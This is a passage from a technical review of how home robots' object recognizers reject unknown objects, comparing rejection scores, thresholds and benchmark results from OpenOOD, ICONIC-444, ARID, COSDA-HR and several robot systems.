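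Setting a separate threshold for each category requires more pictures. With 51 categories and 100 pictures each, the designer needs 5,100. With only 20 pictures each, 5% is a single picture, so one blurred photograph of a mug determines the threshold for all mugs. Rare categories might have to share a threshold with similar ones.

### Hiding known categories to stand in for unknown ones

Some scores have settings that can't be chosen using known objects alone, and a designer may also want to compare several scores before testing on real unknown objects. An open-set test can help with both by leaving some known categories out of training and using them as stand-ins for unknown objects. With handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues leave out four of the ten and average the results over five different splits.

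The difficulty of the test depends on which categories are hidden from the network. Hiding "marker" and keeping "flashlight" creates an unknown that closely resembles a known object, much like the frother. Hiding ten categories of fruit and vegetables from a network that knows tools and crockery would make almost any score look good. It therefore helps to hide look-alikes on purpose and to repeat the test with different splits of hidden and known categories.

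The designer can use the rehearsal to choose the score and settings, but not the final threshold. The final network learns all 51 categories and gives different scores, so the designer has to set the threshold again using its scores on the held-out known objects.

The network may also have already trained on pictures similar to those in the hidden categories. Many recognizers start from a network trained on a very large photo collection, and Krumpl and colleagues warn that this collection may include pictures much like the supposedly unknown ones, which inflates the test result. This is arguably realistic for old household objects, since the robot's network will have trained on pictures of them too, but the test is probably too optimistic for a gadget released last year.

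### A thousand sightings

Error rates can look better than the robot's reports turn out to be, because most of what a robot sees is known. Suppose it makes 1,000 sightings in a flat, and 50 of them show an unknown object. This mix is an assumption, since nobody has counted. The error rates come from a hard test by Chen and colleagues, with 500 known ImageNet categories and 49,000 pictures from 980 unknown categories that resemble ImageNet's:

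| Score | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Known objects rejected, of 950 | Unknown objects accepted, of 50 | Share of "unknown" reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 5.0% | 42.5% | 48 | 21 | 38% |
| Confidence | 23.8% | 24.1% | 226 | 12 | 14% |
| ViM | 23.8% | 11.6% | 226 | 6 | 16% |

With the nearest-neighbour score, the robot reports 77 objects as unknown, and only 29 of them are. At the stricter setting, ViM lets through half as many unknown objects as the confidence does, but five out of six "unknown" reports are false alarms with either score. If *u* is the share of sightings that show unknown objects, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of correct reports is

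*u*(1 − *a*) / [*u*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *u*)*r*].

The share of unknown objects therefore matters as much as the score. If 200 of the 1,000 sightings showed unknown objects, reports based on the nearest-neighbour score would be right 74% of the time with the same recognizer.

Moving from the first row of the table to the third prevents about 15 false acceptances but adds about 179 false rejections. That is worthwhile only if accepting an unknown object is at least 12 times as bad as a needless "unknown", which is a reason to reserve the stricter setting for labels that the network might give to a cat.

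FPR95 figures can't always be used directly in such a calculation, because the abbreviation has two meanings. Earlier in this report, it meant the share of unknown objects accepted when 95% of known ones are accepted. Zhang and colleagues count unknown objects as the positives, so in *OpenOOD v1.5* it means the share of known objects rejected when 95% of unknown ones are rejected.

Chen and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.589 for confidence and 0.466 for ViM on the hard ImageNet test, without defining the measure. Their other results fit the second sense, the share of known objects rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of unknown ones. On aircraft, one score accepts 88.0% of the unknown pictures while rejecting 11.6% of the known ones. Relaxing the threshold to reject only 5% of the known pictures could not reduce the share of unknown ones accepted, so its FPR95 in the first sense would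 be at least 88.0%, but the reported value is 82.2%. In the second sense, the ImageNet figures mean that the robot would accept only two or three of the 50 unknown objects but reject 560 known ones with the confidence score, or 443 with ViM, and fewer than one in ten of its "unknown" reports would be right. In the first sense, it would reject 48 known objects and accept 29 unknown ones with confidence or 23 with ViM, and 30% or 36% of its "unknown" reports would be right.

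### Several views of one object

A robot seldom has to decide from one frame. Suppose it takes ten frames of each object and reports "unknown" if the nearest-neighbour score rejects any of them. If the errors in different frames were independent, an unknown object would be accepted as known with a probability of 0.425¹⁰, or about 0.02%. The same rule would reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of the known objects. It would be better to require at least three rejections in ten, which would give the wrong result for 1.2% of known and 1.9% of unknown objects.

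The network's errors on frames of the same object aren't independent. If they were, those figures would nearly solve the problem. The cat on the sofa shows the same rounded back in all ten frames, so the network computes nearly the same features each time. If the first frame passes, the other nine usually do too.

Suppose the robot accepts 40% of unknown objects as familiar in every frame, and accepts the other 60% in about 4% of frames. The average false acceptance rate per frame is about 42%. After ten frames and the three-rejection rule, the robot has caught nearly all of the second group but none of the first, so it still accepts 40% of the unknown objects. More frames of the same view wouldn't help. Driving around the sofa until the cat's face comes into view might help, because it changes the features. The error per object can't be calculated from the error per frame, so a designer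 who wants to rely on several views has to measure it on the frames the robot would actually take.

### What the large benchmarks found

In the broad comparisons, near unknowns are much harder to detect than far ones. Yang and colleagues tested scores on a network with the ImageNet categories in the 2022 edition of OpenOOD, which ran each method once. The network's confidence had an AUROC of 69.3% on near unknowns and 86.2% on far ones. Energy reached 73.5% and 92.8%, ViM 79.9% and 98.4%, and nearest-neighbour distance 80.8% and 98.0%. ViM and nearest-neighbour distance were nearly perfect on far unknowns, but on near ones they still ranked the unknown picture as more familiar than the known one in about a fifth of all pairs.

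The same collection can count as near in one edition of a benchmark and far in another. The 2022 edition of OpenOOD classed iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of everyday pictures, as near. *OpenOOD v1.5* classes both as far. Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 categories too diverse in meaning to decide which collections are close to them, so they sorted the collections by how well existing scores performed on them. The gap in performance between the two groups is therefore partly a result of the sorting. Their near group now consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures selected by hand. Krumpl and colleagues report that published AUROC values on ImageNet tests of this kind range from 51% to 81% for near unknowns and from 54% to 97% for far ones.

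Zhang and colleagues report that no score is best in every setting. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang and colleagues found maximum logit and energy the most reliable scores across their tests. They advise against activation clipping, which brought no gain on accurate classifiers. On look-alikes, however, the scores differed little. For the harder unknown ImageNet categories, AUROC was 75.01% for confidence, 75.05% for maximum logit and 74.96% for energy. Averaged over all their tests with new categories, confidence and maximum logit differed by 0.01 percentage points.

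Maximum logit and confidence did better mainly at flagging known categories in unusual form. On drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, maximum logit had an AUROC of 86.7% and confidence had 80.5%. This is of doubtful use to a home robot, because an odd-looking mug is still a known object.

In the same study, training on outliers did not help consistently. On small photographs of ten categories, it raised the average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%. On the harder ImageNet unknowns, with pictures of places as outliers, it raised AUROC only from 75.1% to 75.6%, and on the harder of two sets of unknown birds it lowered AUROC from 79.3% to 73.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the outliers resemble the test objects. Web pictures of kitchen gadgets would therefore probably help a home robot more than a larger but random collection.

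ICONIC-444 allows a much cleaner test. Krumpl and colleagues took over 3.1 million pictures of small objects, each falling past a camera in front of a plain blue background. The 444 categories range from 12 kinds of wheat to coins and broken glass. They handled one category at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so known objects should hardly ever turn up among the unknown ones. They then defined four tasks, for example telling seven kinds of almond products apart, and compared 22 scores on two network designs. Near unknowns are other foods, and far unknowns are things like stones and glass. The table gives the share of unknown objects accepted when the threshold rejects 5% or 1% of the known ones:

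| Score | Near, 5% rejected | Near, 1% rejected | Far, 5% rejected | Far, 1% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 69.8% |
| OpenMax | 44.1% | 80.2% | 36.4% | 80.3% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |

Although these networks named 93% to 96% of the known objects correctly and had well-calibrated confidence, a threshold on that confidence still accepted more than two thirds of the near unknowns. A designer should compare scores at the false rejection rate the robot will use. For example, OpenMax is about as good as ViM at 5% but far worse at 1%.

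GRAM, the winner, checks which features respond together in several layers of the network. In the 2022 OpenOOD tests, it did worse than plain confidence on near unknowns for all four sets of known categories. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal to their own pictures, which show single objects on a uniform background. In such pictures, the features of each category form tidy groups, which helps scores that use features. ImageNet photographs lack this advantage because their scenes vary. A crop from a robot's camera probably lies between the two, so neither ranking is enough to choose a score for a home robot.

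In the almond task, with the threshold rejecting 5% of the known objects, GRAM accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts, which is understandable. It also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which would surprise a person. A designer can't assume that a score will reject an object just because it looks obviously foreign to a person. Larger networks, including CLIP, gave no clear advantage.

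### Counting the confident mistakes

All these measures average over every unknown object, including those that the recognizer already finds doubtful. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, a preprint from May 2026, concentrates on objects like the frother at 0.98. Chen and colleagues take only the unknown objects whose softmax confidence reaches a level *t*, usually 0.9, and count how many the system accepts:

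confident false acceptance = (unknown objects with confidence ≥ *t* that the system accepts) / (all unknown objects with confidence ≥ *t*).

Suppose 12 of 40 unknown objects in a flat get a confidence of at least 0.9, and the robot accepts 9 of those 12 and none of the others. The ordinary false acceptance rate is then 9/40, or 23%, but the confident false acceptance rate is 9/12, or 75%. In the preprint's test with 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, 16.3% of all unknown birds passed a confidence threshold, compared with 44.2% of the confidently labelled ones.

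The problem remained with a better network. Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet50, a widely used older network, with DINOv2, which learned its features from a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and tested both on 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft types. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. Confident false acceptance also rose, from 0.484 to 0.869, and from 0.928 to 0.982 when energy was the score.

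This is good evidence against relying on stronger features alone, but it doesn't prove that they make matters worse. Each network has its own set of confidently labelled unknown objects, and the comparison doesn't hold the false rejection rate equal. A system that accepts and correctly names only a tenth of the known aircraft may accept few unknown ones because it accepts few objects of any kind.

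### Checking the evidence for one category

An ordinary rejection score measures how familiar an object looks overall. The method in the preprint, EGUR-A, takes the category that the classifier proposes and tests whether the object has enough in common with that category's training pictures. It makes four checks on the features:

- Support: how far is the object from its nearest neighbours in the proposed category, relative to a limit for that category?
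- Uniqueness: how does this distance compare with the distance to the closest other category?
- Local consistency: what share of the nearest training pictures belong to the proposed category?
- Prototype advantage: how much closer is the category's centre than the nearest other centre, as a fraction of the distance to that other centre?

The software turns each result into a strength between 0 and 1 and keeps only the weakest. Here is how the cat and the frother might fare, with all features and limits invented:

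| Check | Cat, proposed label "cushion" | Strength | Frother, proposed label "flashlight" | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | distance 0.6, limit 1.0 | 0.4 | distance 0.2, limit 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Uniqueness, limit 1 | 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Local consistency, minimum 50% | 9 of 10 neighbours | 0.8 | 10 of 10 neighbours | 1.0 |
| Prototype advantage, minimum 0 | (1.0 − 0.7)/1.0 = 0.3 | 0.3 | (1.0 − 0.3)/1.0 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

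The cat's weakest check is 0.2, so its local risk is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The frother's is 0.4. Taking the minimum of the four strengths prevents the cat's cushion-like neighbours from offsetting its poor uniqueness, as they would in an average.

A second risk comes from the residual, the part of the features outside the space that known objects occupy, which ViM also uses. The final risk is

*r* = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk,

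and the system accepts the label if *r* stays at or below a threshold set on known objects. With α = 0.6 and residual risks of 0.5 for the cat and 0.2 for the frother, the totals are 0.68 and 0.32. A threshold of 0.6 rejects the cat and accepts the frother. Chen and colleagues concede that their method can't separate unknown objects whose features fully overlap with those of a known category.

The software chooses α without using unknown objects. It sets α to 0.2 if, across known objects, the residual risk varies less relative to its average than the local risk does. Otherwise it finds the α that gives the best accuracy on known objects and lowers it by 0.2, though never below 0.2. This correction isn't entirely independent of unknown objects, because it was added after the uncorrected choice did worse on unknown aircraft and ImageNet objects. On a collection of cars not used to design the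 rule, the rule picked the best of the five values tried.

For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues give every score the same false rejection rate. The last four rows show confident false acceptance:

| | Birds | Aircraft | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects rejected, all scores | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| Confidence | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy | 33.3% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
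| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A has the lowest rate in each column. Its improvement over ViM is substantial on birds but small on ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues resampled the test pictures, ViM averaged 34.7%, and the residual alone reached 32.3%, slightly better than the full method. The four checks seem to add little when 500 categories are crowded together.

EGUR-A's gain is also limited to confident mistakes. Across all unknown objects, it accepted 11.6% of the birds, 8.8% of the aircraft and 12.7% of the ImageNet pictures. Plain confidence accepted fewer birds (9.7%), and ViM accepted fewer aircraft (7.8%) and ImageNet pictures (11.6%). A designer who cares equally about every false acceptance has little reason to switch to EGUR-A.

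The aircraft test also offers some evidence for setting a separate threshold for each category. With the four checks alone, confident false acceptance was 24.1% with separate thresholds and 57.7% with thresholds shared by all categories. The shared thresholds rejected slightly fewer known aircraft, 64.7% instead of 69.8%, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in false acceptance.

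The false rejection rates in the table are very high for a home. A robot would report 41% of known objects as unknown at the bird setting and more than two thirds at the aircraft setting. The designer can relax the threshold, and Chen and colleagues report that their method still outperforms the residual alone on birds and aircraft across a practical range of settings. They didn't test household objects specifically, or pictures from a robot. The four checks use only the features of known training pictures, so a designer could try them on an existing recognizer without retraining it, with the threshold set to a false rejection rate the household would tolerate.

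## Results in cluttered rooms and on working robots

The tests on look-alikes used birds, aircraft and almonds, mostly in pictures that show one object clearly. A home robot often sees an object from an odd angle or from across the room. Researchers have collected household pictures with such views, and a few teams have tried to reject unknown objects with systems built for working robots.

### From the turntable to the living room

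Much of this work starts from Lai and colleagues' turntable collection, usually called ROD (RGB-D Object Dataset), in which each object stands alone under constant light. ARID, the Autonomous Robot Indoor Dataset, covers the same 51 categories with three objects in each. Loghmani and colleagues filmed it in ten sessions on different days and at different hours. In each session, they spread about 30 objects around, and a wheeled robot patrolled four fixed points for about an hour, sweeping its camera from side to side at each stop. They moved the objects at random between rounds.

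People then drew more than 120,000 boxes on about 6,000 frames, and a classifier tested on ARID receives these marked regions.

Clutter was the smallest of the three problems that Loghmani and colleagues examined. They trained ResNet-50 on web pictures of the 51 categories and grouped part of ARID by problem. The network correctly named 55.8% of the objects that had other things nearby, but only 27.3% of the partly hidden ones and 23.0% of those in the half of the collection with the smallest pictures. The groups contain different objects, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Covering parts of the training pictures with patches of noise raised accuracy on partly hidden objects to 31.8%. Resizing the training pictures raised accuracy on the small pictures only to 24.0%. A frother across the room may cover too few pixels, and driving the robot closer would probably help more than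 further training.

Training on pictures from the robot itself helps somewhat. ResNet-50 correctly classified 33.7% of ARID's objects after training on the turntable pictures and 38.8% after training on web pictures, which show many more distinct objects. When it trained on ARID and was tested on new objects from the same categories in the same surroundings, it still classified only 54.0% correctly. None of these tests included objects from unknown categories.

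The third collection, COSDA-HR, imitates how a household might teach a robot. For *Object Recognition with Continual Open Set Domain Adaptation for Home Robot*, Kishida, Chen and colleagues (2021) held each object in front of the camera of a Toyota Human Support Robot and turned it by hand. They then steered the robot through an experimental home 22 times, half by day and half at night, with objects in plausible places.

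The collection has 160 objects, ten of each of 16 kinds, such as cups, pens, socks and scissors. Each object is its own category, so the recognizer has to tell the ten cups apart, and an eleventh cup would count as unknown. This is harder than recognizing that something is a cup, and a robot that only tidies up wouldn't need to do it.

COSDA-HR's unknowns are also unusual. Kishida and colleagues marked regions with a general-purpose detector, tuned to miss as little as possible. In a set of tuning pictures, it found 96.7% of the annotated objects, but only 1.5% of its boxes matched one. In the test, every box that overlaps too little with an annotated object counts as unknown, so many of the 15,094 "unknown" pictures are probably bits of furniture or badly framed boxes, and few will resemble a frother. A real robot has to reject such regions too, but success or failure on them is weak evidence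 of how it would handle look-alikes.

### Thresholds learned on a clean table

Fontanel and colleagues used ROD and ARID to test rejection under domain shift. They treated 26 of the 51 categories as known and 25 as unknown. They trained three methods that classify by distance to a category's centre: Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), DeepNNO and B-DOC. Each method began with 11 categories and learned five more at a time, and the results are averages over these steps.

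Without the option to answer "unknown", the three methods correctly named about 65% of the known objects on ROD and about 20% on ARID. With that option, accuracy on ARID's known objects fell to about 7%, so the methods reported as unknown about two-thirds of the known objects they would otherwise have named correctly.

The thresholds are to blame, because the methods set them using clean pictures. An example with invented distances to the nearest category centre shows what happens:

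| | Five known objects | Five unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| On a clean table | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 |
| In a room | 1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 | 1.05, 1.7, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 |

On the table, a threshold of 1.1 separates the two groups perfectly. In the room, poor light and partial views move the known objects away from their centres, and the same threshold rejects four of the five. It also accepts an unknown object, perhaps the frother, whose whisk is too small to see from three metres away. Raising the threshold to 2.0 recovers three of the rejected objects but accepts two more unknown ones, because the groups now overlap.

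Fontanel and colleagues chose their settings in a trial run with hidden categories. Of the 11 initial categories, they hid two, trained on five and added the other four in various steps. Because all the pictures came from the table, the trial didn't reveal the problem, and the resulting settings suit pictures taken there but not those taken in the room.

Thresholds that fit the training pictures tightly can perform worst when the test pictures are different. Fontanel and colleagues also trained the three methods on computer-rendered pictures of the 51 categories. In a later rerun of that test, with rejection allowed, NNO, the simplest method, correctly named 7.8% of ARID's known objects. DeepNNO named 5.4%, and B-DOC, whose separate thresholds had been an advantage on clean data, named 2.2%. Fontanel and colleagues attribute NNO's advantage to its loose threshold, which resulted from low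 confidence and the wide variety of the rendered pictures.

### The 2022 rerun and COW

Cappio Borlino and colleagues reran these tests in 2022 and compared the older methods with COW, which gathers each category into a cluster and computes its threshold from the clusters' size and spacing. They summarize each result by the harmonic mean of two shares:

*H* = 2*AB* / (*A* + *B*),

where *A* is the share of known objects named correctly with rejection allowed and *B* is the share of unknown objects reported as unknown. With *A* = 20% and *B* = 80%, *H* is 32%. A recognizer that rejects everything has *A* = 0 and so scores 0, and one that rejects nothing scores 0 too. (The COW paper describes *A* as accuracy without rejection, but its figures fit the definition given here, which is also that of Fontanel and colleagues.)

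The table gives results in percent. The methods were trained on ROD for the ARID columns and on the hand-held objects for the COSDA-HR columns.

| Method | ARID, named without rejection | ARID, named with rejection | ARID, *H* | COSDA-HR, named without rejection | COSDA-HR, named with rejection | COSDA-HR, *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNO | 18.4 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepNNO | 21.3 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
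| B-DOC | 22.3 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepNNO with rotation task | 33.5 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepNNO with altered pictures | 33.3 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| B-DOC with altered pictures | 31.9 | 12.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| COW | 34.0 | 18.8 | 28.6 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 21.4 |

The middle rows add two techniques meant to prepare a network for surroundings it hasn't seen. One is the rotation task, in which the network also learns to predict how far a picture has been turned. This should make it rely on shape. The other changes the colours, brightness and framing of the training pictures, and searches for the combinations that the network handles worst.

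On COSDA-HR, B-DOC's rejection threshold discarded nearly all of its correct answers. B-DOC correctly named 13.2% of the known objects without rejection and 0.7% with it, a loss of about 95%. Altering the training pictures raised the figure without rejection to 18.2%, but the figure with rejection was still only 0.6%, so the better features did not help once the threshold was applied.

COW has the best harmonic mean on both ARID and COSDA-HR, but comparing it with plain B-DOC, which scored 17.5 and 1.3, overstates its advantage because COW also trains on altered copies of the pictures. The older methods with the added techniques are a fairer comparison, and the best of those reached 25.8 and 17.1. Altered pictures don't explain all of COW's lead. In the test with rendered pictures, Cappio Borlino and colleagues gave B-DOC nearly the same alterations that COW uses, and B-DOC's harmonic mean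 rose to 20.1, compared with 28.1 for COW.

Part of COW's remaining lead on ARID may come from a looser threshold. Solving the formula for *B*, the share of unknown objects caught, gives *AH*/(2*A* − *H*), which is about 60% for COW and 67% for DeepNNO with the rotation task. These figures are rough because the published numbers are averages over several steps and orders of learning. Without rejection, the two methods named almost the same share of known objects. With rejection, COW named 2.8 points more but seems to have caught about 7 points fewer of the unknown ones. At these rates, in a flat with 100 known and 40 unknown objects, COW would correctly name 19 of the known objects and mistake about 16 of the unknown ones for known ones. On COSDA-HR, it appears to have caught only about a third of the unknown pictures.

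Cappio Borlino and colleagues also corrected a problem that had affected a few of the 2021 results, in correspondence with the 2021 team, but they don't list which numbers changed. The basic finding held up. In the rerun, the three older methods averaged 20.7% on ARID without rejection and 6.8% with it, very close to the original 20% and 7%. The results for the improved versions are less certain. The highest harmonic mean on ARID that Fontanel and colleagues had singled out was 27.3, for B-DOC trained with its most useful features hidden. The same combination scored 20.4 in the rerun, perhaps because of the correction or because the new figure averages five random orders of categories.

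### Letting the recognizer see the home first

All the networks in the 2022 comparison were trained from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel pictures, with no pictures of the home before the test. Kishida and colleagues gave their recognizers an advantage by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Some of their methods could also use 205,392 unlabelled regions cut from pictures taken on ten of the robot's trips through the home.

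Their measure suits a household that worries about false acceptances. It sets the threshold so that the recognizer rejects at least 90% of the pictures of unknown objects, then counts the known objects that the recognizer accepts and names correctly. The results are somewhat optimistic because setting that threshold requires knowing which test pictures show unknown objects.

Two methods trained only on the hand-held objects named very few of the known objects correctly, 4.0% with a confidence threshold and 3.0% with OpenMax. UDA, which also learned from the unlabelled pictures, named 15.9%. When no objects were rejected as unknown, the confidence-based recognizer named 15.6% of the known objects and UDA named 35.5%. Filming the home first therefore improved recognition far more than the choice between the two scores did.

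Those figures are for networks that learned all 160 objects at once. Kishida and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a household shows the robot a few objects at a time. The best combination learned the objects in ten batches, with 2,000 stored pictures to prevent forgetting, and named 32.4% without rejection and 17.3% with it. A combination that stored no pictures named only 2.9% with rejection.

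Lighting made little difference, with 17.9% correct by day and 16.0% at night under room lights. The kind of object made an enormous one. The table shows the three easiest and the three hardest kinds. The last column is what remains after the other two:

| Kind of object | Reported as unknown | Named correctly | Given a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bottle | 28.5% | 45.4% | 26.1% |
| Socks | 44.1% | 39.2% | 16.7% |
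| Book | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Plastic bottle | 55.3% | 7.1% | 37.6% |
| Dish | 80.4% | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| Scissors | 89.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% |

Kishida and colleagues note that kinds of object with fewer rejections tend to do better, and they conclude that a better rejection mechanism would help a great deal. That is plausible for socks and books, but less convincing for plastic bottles and scissors, because most of the bottles and all of the scissors that passed the threshold got the wrong name. The wrong name may often have been that of another bottle or another pair of scissors, which wouldn't matter to a robot putting things away.

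### What newer encoders might change

An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into features. The encoders in these tests are small by today's standards, and the results from 2021 and 2022 are best treated as historical. Nobody seems to have repeated either the ROD-to-ARID test with rejection or the COSDA-HR test using a recent pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 or CLIP.

*Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (2023), a baseline study with exactly these encoders, gives some reason to expect better numbers. On a collection of paintings, sketches and photographs, it reports harmonic means that mostly average between about 60 and 73 when a network learns categories in one style and is tested on them in another, mixed with unknown ones. But a sketch normally shows its subject whole and in the middle of the page, so strong features that can handle a change of style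 may still be unable to identify a mug from a few dark pixels.

Kishida and colleagues tried larger ImageNet networks on COSDA-HR. Those with lower ImageNet error tended to do better, but five of the larger networks, including ResNet-50, did worse than the small ResNet-18. In the later tests on aircraft, switching to DINOv2 made the system better at naming known types but also raised the share of confident false acceptances. A repeat on ARID would therefore have to count both naming errors and confident false acceptances at the same false rejection rate.

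Shi, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, find that open-vocabulary detectors, which accept any word as a category, still struggle with domain shift indoors. They built a benchmark in which lighting, layout and objects change one after another. Their method adapts a detector without its original training data. The detector labels images from the new rooms, the software refines these labels by grouping them over time, and the detector then trains on the refined labels.

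Shi and colleagues report gains in detecting objects in a new room, which isn't the same as getting better at rejecting unfamiliar ones. Training a detector on its own labels could even make some false acceptances permanent. If the detector labels the frother a flashlight in every frame, grouping those labels over time won't correct the error.

### Robots at work

Robots that recognize only a fixed set of categories can look very reliable in tests without unknown objects. Broad and Argall (2015), in *Geometry-Based Region Proposals for Real-Time Robot Detection of Tabletop Objects*, built a system for assistive robot arms, which fetch and handle things for people. A depth camera films the table, and the software removes the flat surface, groups the remaining 3D points into clusters, and draws a box around each cluster. A network then classifies the contents of each box into one of 19 categories.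 In 40 scenes of three to eight objects, the best of four networks classified 97% of the objects correctly, at about 12 frames per second.

Every object in those scenes had also been in the training pictures, and Broad and Argall acknowledge that the system would give any new object one of its 19 labels. Its method of drawing boxes is still attractive for rejecting unfamiliar objects. A frother standing on the table forms a cluster even if no network has been trained on frothers, so it would get a box, which many trained detectors fail to give it. But the method depends on gaps between objects, and Broad and Argall expect it to fail where things lie on top of each other. It would presumably also merge a cat pressed into a sofa with the cushions.

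In RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, the organizers announce a set of objects shortly before the start and then add others that they haven't shown to the teams. Shiba, Ono and colleagues (2022) report in *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2022 Team Description Paper* that only a few teams had ever tried to recognize the added objects as unknown.

Their own robot, another Toyota Human Support Robot, put a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance between an object's features and those of the category the network predicted. This method fits a separate distribution to each category, unlike the version in which all categories share a covariance matrix.

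The team ran the system at the World Robot Challenge 2020, where it "successfully recognized some of the unknown objects as unknown". They published no further results, so "some" could mean two out of ten or nine out of ten, and there is no figure for known objects that the robot wrongly rejected. The team won first prize in its category, but the prize was for completing household tasks and doesn't show how well the system rejected unknown objects. The table-clearing trial with Openset RCNN is more informative because it had separate counts for each kind of error.

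Shiba and colleagues' method of preparing training pictures for their detector would also suit a household. They scan each announced object with a phone, turn the scan into pictures from many angles and paste these onto photographs of tables and shelves under varied lighting. With 15 objects and 306 backgrounds, this produces 400,000 labelled pictures in about 15 minutes. The detector then trains for about six hours. These pictures could bring the training features closer to what the robot sees in a room. Real frames are still needed to set the rejection threshold, because pasted objects lack the blur, shadows and contact with other things that push real objects away from their centres.

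### A humanoid that knows its empty table

Instead of modelling the known objects and rejecting everything else, a robot can model the place where it works and treat everything that doesn't belong there as an object. Allgeuer and colleagues do this with AnomNOVIC, a system for NICOL, a humanoid upper body that sits at a table. (Allgeuer and colleagues published it at a conference in July 2026.) It works in four steps:

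1. The robot turns its head through a grid of positions and takes 7,500 pictures of the empty table, with changing light and arm positions. Nobody has to label them.
2. A network learns to reproduce these pictures. During training, the software pastes 2 to 25 images of objects onto each table, and the network has to output the table without them and mark where they were.
3. In use, the network receives a picture of the table with real objects and outputs what the empty table should look like. The software compares the two, combines the differences with the marked regions and draws a box around each object.
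4. A second network, NOVIC, names the contents of each box. It chooses from about 43,000 English nouns, so the user doesn't have to supply a list.

The comparison in the third step gives each pixel on the table a score,

*S* = min(|*r* − *r*′| + |*g* − *g*′| + |*b* − *b*′|, *s*) / *s*,

where *r*, *g* and *b* are the pixel's actual colour values, the primed letters are the predicted ones, and *s* is a constant. Suppose *s* is 300 and the network predicts brown wood with the values 120, 80 and 50. A silver frother at that spot has the values 200, 200 and 205, so the differences add up to 355 and *S* is 1. A faint shadow with the values 100, 65 and 40 gives 45/300, or 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the frother and ignores the shadow (all numbers invented). This score tends to miss grey and white objects, which the marked regions catch, while the marked regions tend to merge neighbouring objects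 that the score can separate.

This method finds objects well. Allgeuer and colleagues measured average precision, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. On pictures of objects from 17 ordinary categories, AnomNOVIC reached 88.2% when only the boxes counted, and 91.2% when another program refined their edges. A typical object measured only about 99 pixels in a frame of 1,920 by 1,440, and some objects were upside down or partly hidden.

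Average precision fell to 49.8% at best when the robot also had to name the objects correctly. When NOVIC could choose only among the 17 correct categories, average precision rose to 66.7%. So the robot usually detected that something was there, and most of the loss in precision came from wrong labels.

The best version of AnomNOVIC found and correctly named 82.6% of the 48 unusual objects that YOLOE had failed on, compared with 14.2% for YOLOE, but the test had only 38 pictures. Only the best detection for each object counted toward the score, so false boxes elsewhere in the picture wouldn't have lowered it. AnomNOVIC had also been trained on 7,500 pictures of the table, which YOLOE's training had not included. That advantage is fair for a robot that stays at one table, but the result doesn't show that AnomNOVIC would be the better detector in an unfamiliar room.

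AnomNOVIC assigns a noun to every box, so it never rejects an object as unknown. If NOVIC labels the frother a toothbrush, it makes the same kind of mistake as a recognizer with 51 categories. But the box and the name come from separate networks, so a designer could withhold the name when NOVIC assigns it a low probability and still report that an object is there. The probability threshold would need the same testing as any other.

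The method's main limit is that it needs a known workspace. Allgeuer and colleagues say it can also work for a robot moving through fixed rooms if the training pictures include the normal variation of those rooms. They tried it inside an aircraft fuselage with a freely moving camera, and it detected objects from viewpoints that weren't in the training pictures. They show examples from this trial but report no error rates.

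With this approach, a network that has learned what the empty sofa looks like can detect a curled-up cat because it covers part of the sofa, even if it looks like a cushion. But a home changes more than a laboratory table, so a moved chair or a new rug would also stand out. The household would have to empty the room before the first pictures were taken, or accept that the system would treat anything left there as part of the room. Allgeuer and colleagues use this effect deliberately to make AnomNOVIC ignore certain objects on the table. In the same way, the robot would not report a frother that always stands on the counter.

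### Reports from people's homes

Products in ordinary homes meet more unusual objects than any laboratory test does, but their owners rarely count the errors. In 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* described complaints from one user in Australia. Google's Gemini model, which describes the pictures from the user's home cameras, repeatedly identified cats as raccoons, although no raccoons live wild in Australia and the user had entered the location. It also identified kangaroos and wallabies as people.

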